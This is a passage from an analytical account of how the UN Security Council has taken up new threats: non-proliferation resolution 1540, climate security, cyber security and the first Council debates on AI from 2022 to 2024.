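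Diplomats fight over such phrases because they reuse them. In January 2025 several delegations defended their proposals by pointing to words that the Council had accepted in 2015, 2020 or 2023. A reference to AI in one statement would make the next one easier to obtain, so a government that wants the Council to stay out of the subject has a reason to resist even a harmless sentence. Security Council Report has proposed that the UN Secretariat keep a running record of agreed language on technology. It lists divisions among the permanent members as a main reason why so little agreed language exists.

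### The gap that resolution 1540 filled

In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from a private network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped build Pakistan's bomb and had also supplied Iran and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia had made many of the parts. Malaysian police found that the company had broken no law.

The treaties of the time barely covered such a business. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments and does not require them to make private trafficking a crime. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons do require national laws, but many members had not passed them, and some countries had never joined.

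President George W. Bush asked the Council in September 2003 for a resolution on the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. The permanent members negotiated a text among themselves for months, and the ten elected members received a draft only in March 2004. The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April, seven months after Bush's request, whereas governments had needed more than a decade to negotiate the convention on chemical weapons.

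Acting under Chapter VII, the Council imposed three main duties on all states:

1. They must not support, in any form, non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
2. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to do most of these things, particularly for terrorist purposes, or to attempt, assist or finance them.
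3. They must control the materials involved. This means keeping accounts of them, guarding them physically, policing borders, and regulating exports, transit and the financing of such trade, with penalties for offenders.

A non-state actor is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so these duties do not cover a government's own weapons programme. This limit would matter a great deal in an AI resolution built on the same model.

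Most of the remaining paragraphs make weaker demands. The Council called on states to strengthen the existing treaties and to help one another, and it recognised that national lists of controlled goods were useful without requiring states to have them. The word "appropriate" also leaves each government much discretion. A small island state and a country with a large chemical industry can comply with very different laws, and the Council set no standard for judging whether a modest law is adequate.

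### The objections, and what changed

On 22 April 2004, six days before the vote, about 50 governments spoke in an open Council debate. Few disputed the danger, but many disliked the idea of 15 governments writing laws for all the others.

India, which was not on the Council, objected to the Council assuming new and wider powers to legislate for the world, and said it would not accept outside norms on matters within its jurisdiction. Indonesia said that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that a body of 15 states did not represent the UN's membership, and that the Council could hardly supervise disarmament when five of its members had both nuclear weapons and a veto.

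Other governments accepted the resolution as an exception. Algeria's delegate said that the Charter clearly gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the danger was urgent and no binding international rules existed. Switzerland said that such obligations belonged in treaties, and that the Council could step in only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need.

The permanent members had agreed, so the sponsors needed only four more votes. They sought the support of all ten elected members, presumably because they were asking every government to pass laws, and a split vote would have given reluctant governments an excuse not to. China had them drop a reference to interdicting shipments, which might have seemed to authorize boarding ships at sea. States without nuclear weapons obtained a reminder in the preamble that all states must meet their disarmament obligations.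 The sponsors also added a paragraph stating that nothing in the resolution would alter rights and duties under the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart.

Pakistan also worried that Chapter VII would allow the use of force against a country with weak laws. The UK and the US answered in the debate that the resolution did not authorise force, and that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Pakistan voted for the resolution.

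### Reports without inspectors

The Council created a committee of all its members, for no more than two years, and gave states six months to report to it. By April 2006, 129 states had reported. By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), and 157 had named an official as a point of contact. In 2025 the Committee took part in 26 events to explain the rules, and 42 states spoke at an open briefing it held that October.

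A first report requires little of a state. The government describes its own laws, and the Committee's experts enter the details in a table, along with what they find in published legislation. The Committee says that these tables do not measure compliance. It has no inspectors, so it cannot check whether anyone guards a laboratory described in a report. It does not publish a list of offenders and has never had the power to impose penalties. Even in the 2016 resolution that followed the Committee's second full review, the Council mainly urged states to do more on finance, exports and securing materials. It also asked them to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology", but did not say which ones or how.

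The resolution has nonetheless changed national law, including in the countries that complained most. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in June 2005. Malaysia, where the centrifuge factory had broken no law, passed a strategic trade act in 2010. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the Khan affair had embarrassed all three governments in different ways. But a government trying to pass an unpopular trade law finds it useful to say that the Security Council requires it.

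The Committee has also continued well past its original two-year term. The Council renewed it in 2006, 2008 and 2011, gave it two short extensions while the pandemic delayed a review, and in November 2022 extended it for ten more years. The next full review is due by December 2027.

The 1540 Committee has lasted many years but is still weak. In March 2026 it had no chair, because Council members were still bargaining over who would lead which committee, and three of the nine posts in its group of experts were vacant. The experts need the Committee's approval for their proposals, and a single objection can block one. The US wants them to have more freedom and complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept them away from regional meetings. Russia insists that the Committee should direct them strictly and accuses others of stretching their mandate. The UK government's *Resolution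 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a statement to the Council in March 2026, welcomes agreement on the year's programme of work as something that "cannot be taken for granted".

So even a permanent member that voted for the duties can make it harder to help other states carry them out, without using its veto. A no-objection rule gives the same power to all 15 members.

### May the Council make permanent rules for everyone?

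Critics of resolutions 1373 and 1540 rely on Article 39, under which the Council must find a threat to the peace before it imposes measures. They argue that the threat must be a particular situation and that the measures should end when the situation does. Matthew Happold, a British international lawyer, argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers in resolution 1373 by laying down general rules against an abstract danger that might never end.

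They add that treaties protect the states that sign them. A government helps negotiate a treaty, or at least decides whether to join, and it can usually leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, whereas a state cannot withdraw from resolution 1540 without leaving the UN.

Defenders reply that Article 39 does not confine a threat to one place. Khan's network moved its work to wherever the law was weakest, so an order addressed to Pakistan or Malaysia alone would have sent the business elsewhere. Defenders also rely on the open-ended wording of Article 41 and on every UN member's promise in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. The German lawyer Stefan Talmon accepted in 2005 that the Council could legislate, but warned that its laws would work only if they reflected the general will of the states that had to apply them.

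No court has settled the argument. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia came closest in 1995, when it had to decide whether the Council had acted lawfully in creating the tribunal. The judges said that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense and that the Council is not above the law, but they found that the Council had wide discretion in choosing its measures and upheld the tribunal.

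States' actions since 2004 support the defenders more than what states said at the time. Nearly all of them reported, and the Council has renewed the Committee each time without a vote against. But the law they have accepted is narrow. The general duties that have lasted concern terrorists, or private groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, whom no government openly supports. The Council has not tried to impose permanent rules on something that governments themselves want to keep doing.

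A rule with an expiry date meets part of the objection. In July 2002 the Council voted unanimously to shield peacekeepers from countries outside the International Criminal Court from prosecution there, but only for 12 months. Three members abstained when the Council renewed the rule in 2003, and in 2004 the US withdrew its draft for a third year because it could not find enough votes. The duties in resolutions 1373 and 1540 have no expiry date. Repealing them would take nine votes and no veto, so one permanent member could keep them in force even if every other state they bind wanted them repealed.

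## Climate and cyber security: how new threats reached the Council, 1998–2026

Climate change and hacking are harder for the Council to regulate than terrorism and nuclear smuggling, because its members would also have to restrict themselves. Three of its permanent members, China, Russia and the US, are among the largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and governments run many of the most damaging cyber operations. Supporters of action on climate asked the Council for a mandate. Russia started the campaign on cyber security, which went mainly through the General Assembly.

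### What the islands asked for

The UK brought climate change to the Council on 17 April 2007, in a ministerial debate on energy, security and climate. The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77 and China, the two main blocs of developing countries, wrote beforehand to object that the Council was intruding on the work of the General Assembly and the UN's Economic and Social Council. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2021) adds that both blocs were divided, because several of their members wanted the Council involved.

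Those members included Pacific island states that feared losing their land to the sea. Nauru, which has about 10,000 people, sent the Council their proposals in the *Letter dated 15 July 2011 from the Permanent Representative of Nauru* (2011). Five days later Nauru's president, Marcus Stephen, spoke for the group in a debate that Germany had called. According to a United Nations summary, he asked the Council to formally recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security, as great as nuclear proliferation or terrorism.

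His practical requests were modest. He asked that the Secretary-General appoint a special representative to analyse the likely effects of climate change on security, and assess whether the UN could cope with those effects. Nauru restated these requests in a United Nations speech that September and called them "the absolute minimum necessary".

The Council did neither. Members were still arguing over a presidential statement when the July debate began, and the US ambassador, Susan Rice, said that failing to agree on one would be "pathetic". They agreed on the text before the meeting ended. In it, they said that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate some existing threats, and that the Secretary-General's reports should cover it where it was driving a conflict. They also named the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate on emissions,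 as the key instrument for dealing with climate change. The statement had little effect until 2018, when three UN bodies set up a small team, the Climate Security Mechanism, to analyse the links between climate change and conflict.

Supporters made more progress when they wrote about particular places. In March 2017 Council members visited the Lake Chad region, where Niger's president told them that the armed group Boko Haram would not have taken root if the lake had not shrunk. Later that month the Council adopted a resolution which recognised that drought, water scarcity and other effects of climate change were harming the region's stability, and called for better assessment of the risks. Diplomats then reused the wording in texts on Somalia, Mali, Sudan and other countries.

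### An expert group without a vote

In July 2020, Germany proposed a resolution on climate and security as a whole, with the support of nine other Council members. The draft would have required the Secretary-General to report on the subject within six months and every two years after that, appoint the special representative that Nauru had wanted, and identify climate advisers to send to UN missions. China and Russia opposed the draft, but the strongest opposition came from the US, whose ambassador reportedly had orders from Washington to block any such text. Germany withdrew it before the debate.

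The draft had also included an informal expert group, which its ten supporters could set up without a resolution. They announced that they would do so, and in August 2020 they wrote to the Secretary-General to explain how the group would work. Experts from their diplomatic missions in New York would meet UN officials regularly to discuss climate risks in countries on the Council's agenda, especially before the Council renewed a UN mission's mandate.

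The founders had planned to call the group an expert group "of the Security Council", but China and Russia objected. The founders settled for "of Members of the Security Council", to make clear that the group was not a subsidiary organ. China and Russia also opposed letting the UN Secretariat run it, so in 2021 the co-chairs did the administrative work themselves.

All 15 Council members attended the group's first meeting, on Somalia, in November 2020. China wrote the day before to say that sending an expert did not mean it was joining the group. Russia came as an observer and stayed away from the next two meetings. The US joined in March 2021, two months after President Biden took office.

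### The veto of December 2021

With the US now in favour, Ireland and Niger tried again for a resolution. Their draft, described in Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022), was more cautious than Germany's and left out the special representative. It provided for a single report by the Secretary-General within two years, covering countries and regions already on the Council's agenda and recommending how to deal with the risks. It also encouraged UN missions to employ climate specialists where appropriate. None of these provisions would have required a government to cut its emissions.

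China, India and Russia objected in nearly identical letters. They wrote that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns", and that the Council would encroach on the climate convention, where all states take part and decide by consensus. Neither China nor Russia said publicly how it would vote.

On 13 December 2021, 12 members voted for the draft, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was the veto. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, well over half the UN's members. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* summarises what each of the three said:

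- **Russia** said that the draft drew a general link between climate and security and so diverted attention from the real causes of particular conflicts. It objected to giving UN political staff a mandate to reach conclusions on the subject. It also accused the sponsors of ignoring its questions, and noted that 80 states had not co-sponsored the draft.
- **India** wanted climate questions kept out of a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. It suspected rich countries of changing the subject because they had not delivered the money they had promised. In his own text of the speech, Tirumurti (2021), in *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*, the Indian ambassador attributes the draft to "a desire to evade responsibility in the appropriate forum".
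- **China** accepted that climate change could affect peace, but thought that food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources were likelier causes of conflict. It preferred to deal with the problem country by country, and feared that the draft would give developed countries a new excuse to avoid their commitments.

The three objectors were partly right about the science. Security Council Report cites a 2019 study by Katharine Mach and colleagues, in which leading social scientists ranked climate low among the causes of armed conflict, below poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a history of war. It also cites a 2017 review by Kendra Sakaguchi and colleagues, who found that 62 per cent of the studies they examined linked climate variables to more conflict. The sponsors had not equated climate change with war, and this evidence is consistent with the usual view among supporters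 that climate change makes existing dangers worse.

India's complaint about money and representation had more political force because some supporters shared part of it. Kenya voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it, saying it was risky to adopt such a text without broad agreement. Its ambassador also asked why some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed away from climate commitments in Glasgow a month earlier.

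Four days before the vote, Russia had offered an alternative, a presidential statement on the Sahel that mentioned climate change among the region's problems. Some members thought it worth considering, but others saw it as a diversion, and the Council had dropped it by the end of the year.

### What the expert group achieved

The group kept meeting after the veto because it had never depended on a resolution. It met three times in 2021 and six times in 2022. Four of the 2022 meetings dealt with Iraq, Mali, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and West Africa, each about a month before a UN mission's mandate came up for renewal. At each one, a senior official from the mission described how it was handling climate risks, and diplomats could use the information in the renewal negotiations.

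By the end of October 2025 it had held six more meetings that year, on subjects including Haiti and Libya, according to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Guyana, Panama, Slovenia and South Korea chaired it. Members also travelled to Nigeria in 2024 and spent six days in Chad in December 2025, according to buildingtrust.si, a site about Slovenia's Council term.

It is hard to show that any of this changed the Council's decisions. The UN Climate Security Mechanism's *Tracking the Security Council's Practice on Climate, Peace and Security* counts more than 100 decisions that mention climate-related pressures, including mandates for 18 missions, ten of them still active. The count is generous because it comes from a search for 25 terms. The increase also began in 2017, three years before the group existed, and peaked in 2021, the group's first full year.

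Security Council Report gives a simpler reason why the wording survived in 2022. Permanent members did not want to veto an entire peacekeeping mission over a sentence about climate. Brazil and India voted to renew the mission in Mali despite disliking the sentence. Supporters won an addition to the South Sudan mission's mandate, the task of assessing climate risks as part of its humanitarian aid work, and China and Russia abstained. On Afghanistan, Brazil and India would not accept "climate change", and the United Arab Emirates broke the deadlock by suggesting "drought".

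Climate wording fared worse in presidential statements, because no mission depends on them and any one member can block them. One statement mentioned climate change in 2022, compared with four in 2021. In December 2022, Gabon held up India's draft statement on counter-terrorism because the draft left out climate change. India then dropped its opposition to climate wording in Gabon's draft on cooperation with the African Union, and Gabon withdrew its demand, but Russia still blocked Gabon's draft.

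The group probably helped a majority defend wording it already wanted, and it gave elected members a way to hand their work to their successors. It could not change the permanent members' positions. By late 2025 China, Russia and the US all had strong reservations about the subject again, and the 2011 statement was still the Council's only text devoted to it. According to a UN summary, the US told the Council that November that it wanted the UN to go "back to basics". China, however, still accepted case-by-case analysis. Kyed and Chambers (2026), in *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council*, think that coordinated, pragmatic work can preserve much of the progress, despite funding cuts and the American withdrawal from climate commitments.

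This informal group is the model for the one on technology that Security Council Report has proposed.

### Cyber security: six expert groups and a split

In December 1998 the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on information technology and international security, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Governments disagreed even on the name of the subject. Western governments usually use "cyber security" to mean the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia prefers "information security", which some governments use more broadly to include what people read and watch online, and therefore state control over that content.

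The Assembly then turned to groups of governmental experts. The first, with 15 members, met in 2004 and 2005, and five more followed by 2021. Their reports established that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to states' use of computers. In 2015 the experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms. For example, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks. They should also respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure.

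The fifth group failed to agree on a report in 2017, and in 2018 the Assembly adopted two competing resolutions. The American resolution set up a sixth expert group with limited membership, and the Russian one created an open-ended working group that every UN member could join. The two bodies did much the same job from 2019 to 2021, and both produced consensus reports. Only the open format continued, in another working group that the Assembly had already set up in December 2020 to run from 2021 to 2025, chaired by Singapore.

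That group built a directory so that governments can reach the right official during a serious cyber incident, before anyone retaliates. It opened in 2024, and 121 states had named contacts by January 2026. On 11 July 2025 the group agreed by consensus to recommend a permanent successor. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls it the UN's first permanent mechanism on the subject. The Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16, about 27 years after Russia's first resolution.

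### The Global Mechanism

The new body, usually called the Global Mechanism, deals with states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs) where this affects international security. It is a permanent intergovernmental body open to all UN members, and it cannot bind any of them. Its mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures such as the directory, and help for countries with weak cyber defences.

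The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security works in five-year cycles. For four years states hold an annual plenary and meetings of two thematic groups, and in the fifth they hold a review conference, the first in 2030. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that states will use the review to reconsider how the Mechanism works, not whether it continues. Because the Mechanism is permanent, diplomats should no longer have to spend time arguing over what will replace each temporary group, but they also lose the deadline that used to push them to agree.

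Decisions require consensus, which EU Cyber Direct says gives every state a de facto veto. Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that works on digital policy and human rights, is a little more hopeful because UN bodies often apply consensus flexibly, so a government with doubts can let a text pass. It warns, however, that reading the rule as unanimity would slow the work and weaken the results.

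The two thematic groups are meant for detailed discussion with technical experts. Australia and Egypt lead one, on emerging threats to critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other, on the skills and institutions that countries need to protect that infrastructure. Both groups are informal and report to the plenary, and only the plenary can adopt anything. They are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

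States spent much of their early effort on procedure. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that they elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair in March 2026, though Russia complained about how her candidacy had been approved beforehand. Iran and Russia wanted changes to the agenda, and Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records no final agreement on those changes or on who should lead the thematic groups.

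López settled the agenda before the first plenary, held in New York on 20–24 July 2026. States adopted it for 2026 and 2027 without objection. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that most delegations welcomed her choice of leaders for the thematic groups, but that some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that all states should have chosen the leaders.

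Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. López asked the objecting states to reconsider, but they refused. Defenders of the procedure pointed out that the states complaining about it had agreed to it in 2025. The procedure is still a serious handicap, because private companies own and run much of the world's digital infrastructure.

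Delegations discussed ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays), damage to undersea cables, and the use of AI to find security weaknesses and write convincing fraudulent messages. The Mechanism has more room to address AI than the earlier working group, which had no mandate on it, but some delegations warned against repeating the work of other UN bodies. States discuss military AI separately, in the General Assembly's First Committee.

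The oldest disagreement, over whether states need new legally binding agreements, remains unresolved. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation again pressed for them. Other governments think existing law and norms are enough if states apply them. Both camps can block a decision, so the first cycle is unlikely to produce a treaty or formally end talk of one. Practical work on the directory is more likely to succeed because Russia also wants to improve it.

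### Cyber security in the Council

While the Assembly wrote norms, the Council discussed cyber security mostly in informal settings. Spain and Senegal held the first Arria-formula meeting on the subject in November 2016. By the end of 2025, members had held 23 meetings on technology of all kinds, nearly two-thirds of them Arria-formula meetings, according to Security Council Report.

Estonia, then an elected member, organised the first formal debate on cyber threats in June 2021. Speakers largely repeated what they had agreed in the Assembly. Estonia then asked other members about a draft presidential statement that expressed concern about malicious use of the technology and noted that existing legal obligations apply to it. Most liked its aims, but members disagreed over the wording on international law, and some feared a Council text would interfere with the Assembly's talks. Estonia gave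 up on the statement, and by March 2026 the Council still had no text of its own on cyber security.

South Korea's debate on 20 June 2024 was more concrete. Speakers discussed attacks on hospitals and how cyber operations affect the Council's existing work on sanctions and peacekeeping. South Korea suggested that the Council request regular reports on the threat. Germany thought the Council could investigate cyber conflicts or help to settle them. In a joint statement for 63 states and the European Union, South Korea said that the Council's work must reinforce the Assembly's. France, the UK and the US supported the statement.

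Russia opposed regular Council meetings on the subject. It argued that duplication could undo decades of work in the Assembly, and that until governments could reliably identify attackers, the debate might become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". Egypt warned the Council not to act as a legislature on matters that needed every state's participation. Brazil had made a similar point in 2023 but accepted that the Council might have to respond to a specific incident that endangered peace.

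Russia's point about identifying attackers is serious, though also convenient for a government that others often accuse. Investigators may trace an attack to a computer without learning who ordered it, because attackers work through other people's machines and plant false clues. To hold a state responsible, the accuser must also show that the state directed, funded or supported the attackers, or at least knowingly tolerated them.

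In February 2020 Georgia told the Council that a cyber attack the previous October had hit its government offices, courts and media. Members discussed the attack on 5 March in a closed session under "any other business". Estonia, the UK and the US then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia replied that nobody had produced evidence, and the Council took no action.

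Governments have sent the Council many similar letters. Albania accused Iran of a cyberattack in 2022, and Iran has complained about the Stuxnet attack on its nuclear plants. In the examples Security Council Report examined, no government called the incident a use of force or an armed attack. Few such letters invoke Article 39. Governments may not want to set a legal threshold that others could later apply to them.

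Lebanon asked for an emergency meeting after thousands of pagers and other devices exploded across the country on 17 and 18 September 2024. It described the explosions as the result of a cyber operation, and the Council met on 20 September. At that meeting, Russia, the permanent member most opposed to the Council's involvement in cyber security, advised Lebanon to use the General Assembly's directory of contacts to find out what had happened.

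### Why cyber security got a forum

Climate change had a treaty with annual conferences long before the Council debated it, so opponents of the climate draft could argue that the subject already had a forum. Cyber security had no global forum when Russia raised it in 1998, but once the Assembly's cyber talks were under way, Russia and others used the same argument to keep it out of the Council. A government that wants to keep AI out of the Council can make this argument too, as soon as another UN body is working on AI.

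Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the climate resolution, and Russia did. The cyber campaign used a different forum, the Global Mechanism, but there any government can block a decision. States accepted a permanent body on those terms partly because it cannot investigate an attack, name the attacker or impose a penalty, and so threatens none of them. The climate draft would not have imposed penalties either, but Russia objected to creating a new area of Council work, and the Council can later issue binding orders on subjects on its agenda.

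The Assembly's route was slow, but it produced norms that governments now cite against each other and a directory they can use in a crisis. The climate campaign produced no general rules, but it added practical instructions, which UN staff have to carry out, to the mandates of missions in places such as Somalia and South Sudan. Neither campaign has stopped a powerful state from doing something it wanted to do.

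Security Council Report suggests small arms as an example of how the Assembly and the Council might share the work, though it notes that the comparison with cyber security is inexact. In 2001 a UN conference called by the Assembly agreed on a programme to control the illicit trade. The Council used its own powers in particular wars, through arms embargoes, panels that traced smuggling routes, and peacekeepers who collected weapons. It did not need a general resolution on small arms to do this, and adopted its first only in 2013, 14 years after first debating the subject.

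## The first Council meetings on AI, 2022–2024

Like cyber security, AI came to the Council through an informal meeting. China hosted the meeting, on emerging technologies, in 2021, and its ambassador later described it as the first time such technologies, including AI, had come to the Council's attention. Over the next three years, members held formal briefings on technology, scientific developments and AI. Speakers made many appeals for rules, but few said what the Council should do about them.

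### The American briefing of May 2022

The US presided over the Council in May 2022 and gave one of its two signature events to technology. Security Council Report's *Technology and Security* (2022) describes the theme as the use of digital technologies in maintaining peace, so the discussion started with how the UN could use new tools.

Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the meeting that UN staff in Yemen had used satellite and mapping tools to monitor the ceasefire around Hodeidah, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Technology and security* (2022). In Libya, she said, the UN mission had held five online consultations, each with more than 1,000 people, and mediators had used AI to help run such consultations. She also cited estimates that malicious uses of digital technology for political or military ends had nearly quadrupled since 2015.

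Nanjala Nyabola, a digital rights researcher, made the most specific request, asking the Council to press companies to accept a worldwide moratorium on developing and selling surveillance technology. But she warned members not to take the discussion as an invitation to militarise the internet. Both briefings mentioned AI only in passing, as an aid to mediators and a possible source of discrimination.

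### The British meeting of 18 July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. The UK was planning an AI safety summit for autumn 2023. It held the Council presidency that July and called the first formal Council meeting on AI. Nobody objected to the agenda, and all 15 members spoke. Their speeches are in the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2023).

At the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported some governments' calls for a new UN body for AI. The body would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and would "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He named three models that do different work. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research.

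Guterres did not say which of these jobs mattered most, although the choice would largely decide how much governments resisted. A panel that summarises research would require little from governments, while an inspectorate would need access to companies and data centres. He acknowledged that AI would be hard to police, because powerful models were already widely available, people could move them around the world almost without trace, and private companies led their development. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

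He also previewed *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief he was about to publish. In it he would ask governments to:

- write national strategies for the responsible design and use of AI
- negotiate norms for military uses of AI, with companies and other outsiders involved
- agree on a global framework for overseeing AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism
- conclude by 2026 a treaty banning autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot be used in line with the laws of war.

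Separately, he urged states to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

Guterres addressed nearly all of this to governments in general. He asked the Council only to "exercise leadership" and show the way towards common measures on transparency, accountability and oversight. He did not ask for a Council vote on the new body, which governments could create without one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic and one of the two outside experts, said that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. He said there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities, so companies knew far more about these systems than the officials trying to regulate them. He warned that grand policies would fail if nobody could measure whether a system complied. He did not propose a task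 for the Council.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security, which would study near-term and long-term dangers and advise members. He thought experts would find it easier to agree than diplomats would. Nobody at the meeting proposed any other new Council body, and no member took up his suggestion.

### What Russia and China said

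In July 2023, Russia and China disagreed on whether AI was a subject for the Security Council.

Dmitry Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, said that the choice of the Council chamber for the discussion was "not obvious to us". He complained that the British concept note listed assorted technological trends but did not show any organic connection between AI and international peace and security, "at least not yet". He then read out a chatbot's reply that AI could threaten peace, which listed cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. The reply did not support his conclusion that a general link between AI and such threats was "somewhat artificial".

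Russia's representative argued more persuasively that it would be counterproductive for the Council to duplicate work under way elsewhere. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva and cyber security in a working group of the General Assembly. He said experts would first have to establish what the risks were, which was likely to take years. Russia also opposed any "supranational oversight bodies for AI". Guterres had spoken of administering rules that governments agreed, so the new body he proposed might have escaped this objection if it only advised. An agency with powers of inspection probably would not have.

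China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did not object to the Council as a forum. He said that it could study in depth how AI was being used in conflicts and its effects, and add to the UN's tools for peace. He also wanted governments to set up systems to warn of risks and respond to them, and to make sure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He criticized American restrictions on technology without naming the US, accusing certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the progress of others.

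The three Western permanent members welcomed the discussion without asking the Council to decide anything. The UK set out four principles for AI and promoted its summit. France called the UN an irreplaceable framework, but looked to the talks in Geneva for rules on autonomous weapons. The US came closest to describing a role for the Council, welcoming further discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or others that misused AI to undermine peace. But it spent longer promoting its own voluntary declaration on military AI.

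Brazil, an elected member, shared some of Russia's doubts about the Council as a forum for AI. Its ambassador said AI was mostly a civilian technology and that concentrating the discussion in the Council would treat it too much as a security matter. He thought the General Assembly was better suited to a long-term discussion. Unlike Russia, Brazil said the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI.

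### What the smaller members asked for

Eight of the elected members were smaller states, and their speeches often called for rules. Most of these calls were not addressed to the Council, even though the speakers were sitting in it.

| Member | What it asked of the Council | What it asked of governments or the wider UN |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | Monitor AI closely, address threats in good time, and push for strong governance | A global agreement on common standards, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
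| Switzerland | Monitor AI, anticipate its risks, and encourage UN missions to use it responsibly | A common framework shared with companies and researchers |
| Albania | Play a role in promoting standards of state behaviour and assessing risks | National and international safeguards, with clear lines of responsibility |
| Ecuador | Not neglect the use of robots in war | A legally binding framework for AI |
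| Ghana | Engage further with the UN's digital strategy for peacekeeping | Principles negotiated by all UN members, and voluntary exchanges of information |
| United Arab Emirates | Nothing specific | Commonly agreed rules, without overregulation |
| Gabon | Nothing specific | A UN regulatory framework with control mechanisms |
| Mozambique | Nothing specific | A treaty if credible evidence shows that AI threatens human existence |

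Malta, Switzerland and Albania made the clearest requests. All three wanted the Council to watch for danger, and Malta spoke of an "anticipatory role". Switzerland added that the Council should be guided by whatever the General Assembly concluded about the legal framework. None of the eight asked for a resolution, a committee or a regular report, so the Council had no text to adopt even if it agreed with them.

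Ghana argued against giving the Council the main role. Its delegate said that developing principles should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because every UN member had an equal stake. He also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other about their AI-enabled systems, policies and programmes to reduce the chance of unintended conflict. This was one of the more practical suggestions of the day, because governments could do it without agreeing on whether AI needed a treaty.

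Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates disagreed about timing. Mozambique was willing to negotiate a treaty on existential risk only once there was credible evidence of such a risk. The Emirati minister thought companies and others would be willing to cooperate only for a short time, and that governments should agree on rules before a crisis. He also worried that rigid rules would hold back research in emerging economies.

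In December 2023, the last month of their Council terms, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on AI's effects on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation, according to Security Council Report. Both had raised the problem in July.

### Switzerland's attempt to make it regular

Switzerland spent much of 2024 trying to make the Council's occasional discussions regular. In May it held an Arria-formula meeting on science and peace. In August it took Council members to sessions in Geneva on new technologies. As Council president in October, it arranged a formal briefing and proposed a presidential statement.

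The briefing, on 21 October, was mainly about technology that connects brains to machines. Jocelyne Bloch, a neurosurgeon, and Grégoire Courtine, a neuroscientist, described how they had helped paralysed people walk. One implant records activity in the part of the brain that controls the legs, AI software decodes it, and another implant stimulates the spinal cord below the injury. Courtine said their patients could also control a drone by thought, and that armies might one day use the technology.

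The UN Security Council's *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024) records a warning from Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, about future AI systems that might match human flexibility across many tasks. People could lose control of such systems or fail to keep the systems' goals in line with human values. He suggested that the Council regularly discuss future technologies and ask for annual briefings on a report about science and security that the Secretary-General already wrote for the General Assembly.

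Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, made nearly the same request while presiding over the Council. He recommended that the Secretary-General regularly inform the Council about scientific advances, either in an annual briefing or in his existing reports. The UK wanted scientific analysis in reports and briefings on conflicts already on the Council's agenda. China supported bringing science and technology into the Council's work gradually. Russia said it would be premature for the Council to pre-empt talks under way elsewhere.

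By then Swiss diplomats had been negotiating their statement for more than two weeks. Security Council Report's *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024) describes what happened to it. Switzerland circulated a draft on 4 October, which invited the Secretary-General to:

1. consider scientific advances when the UN analysed conflicts, tried to prevent them and planned its missions
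2. brief the Council on the subject every year
3. cover it in his reports on particular countries and conflicts.

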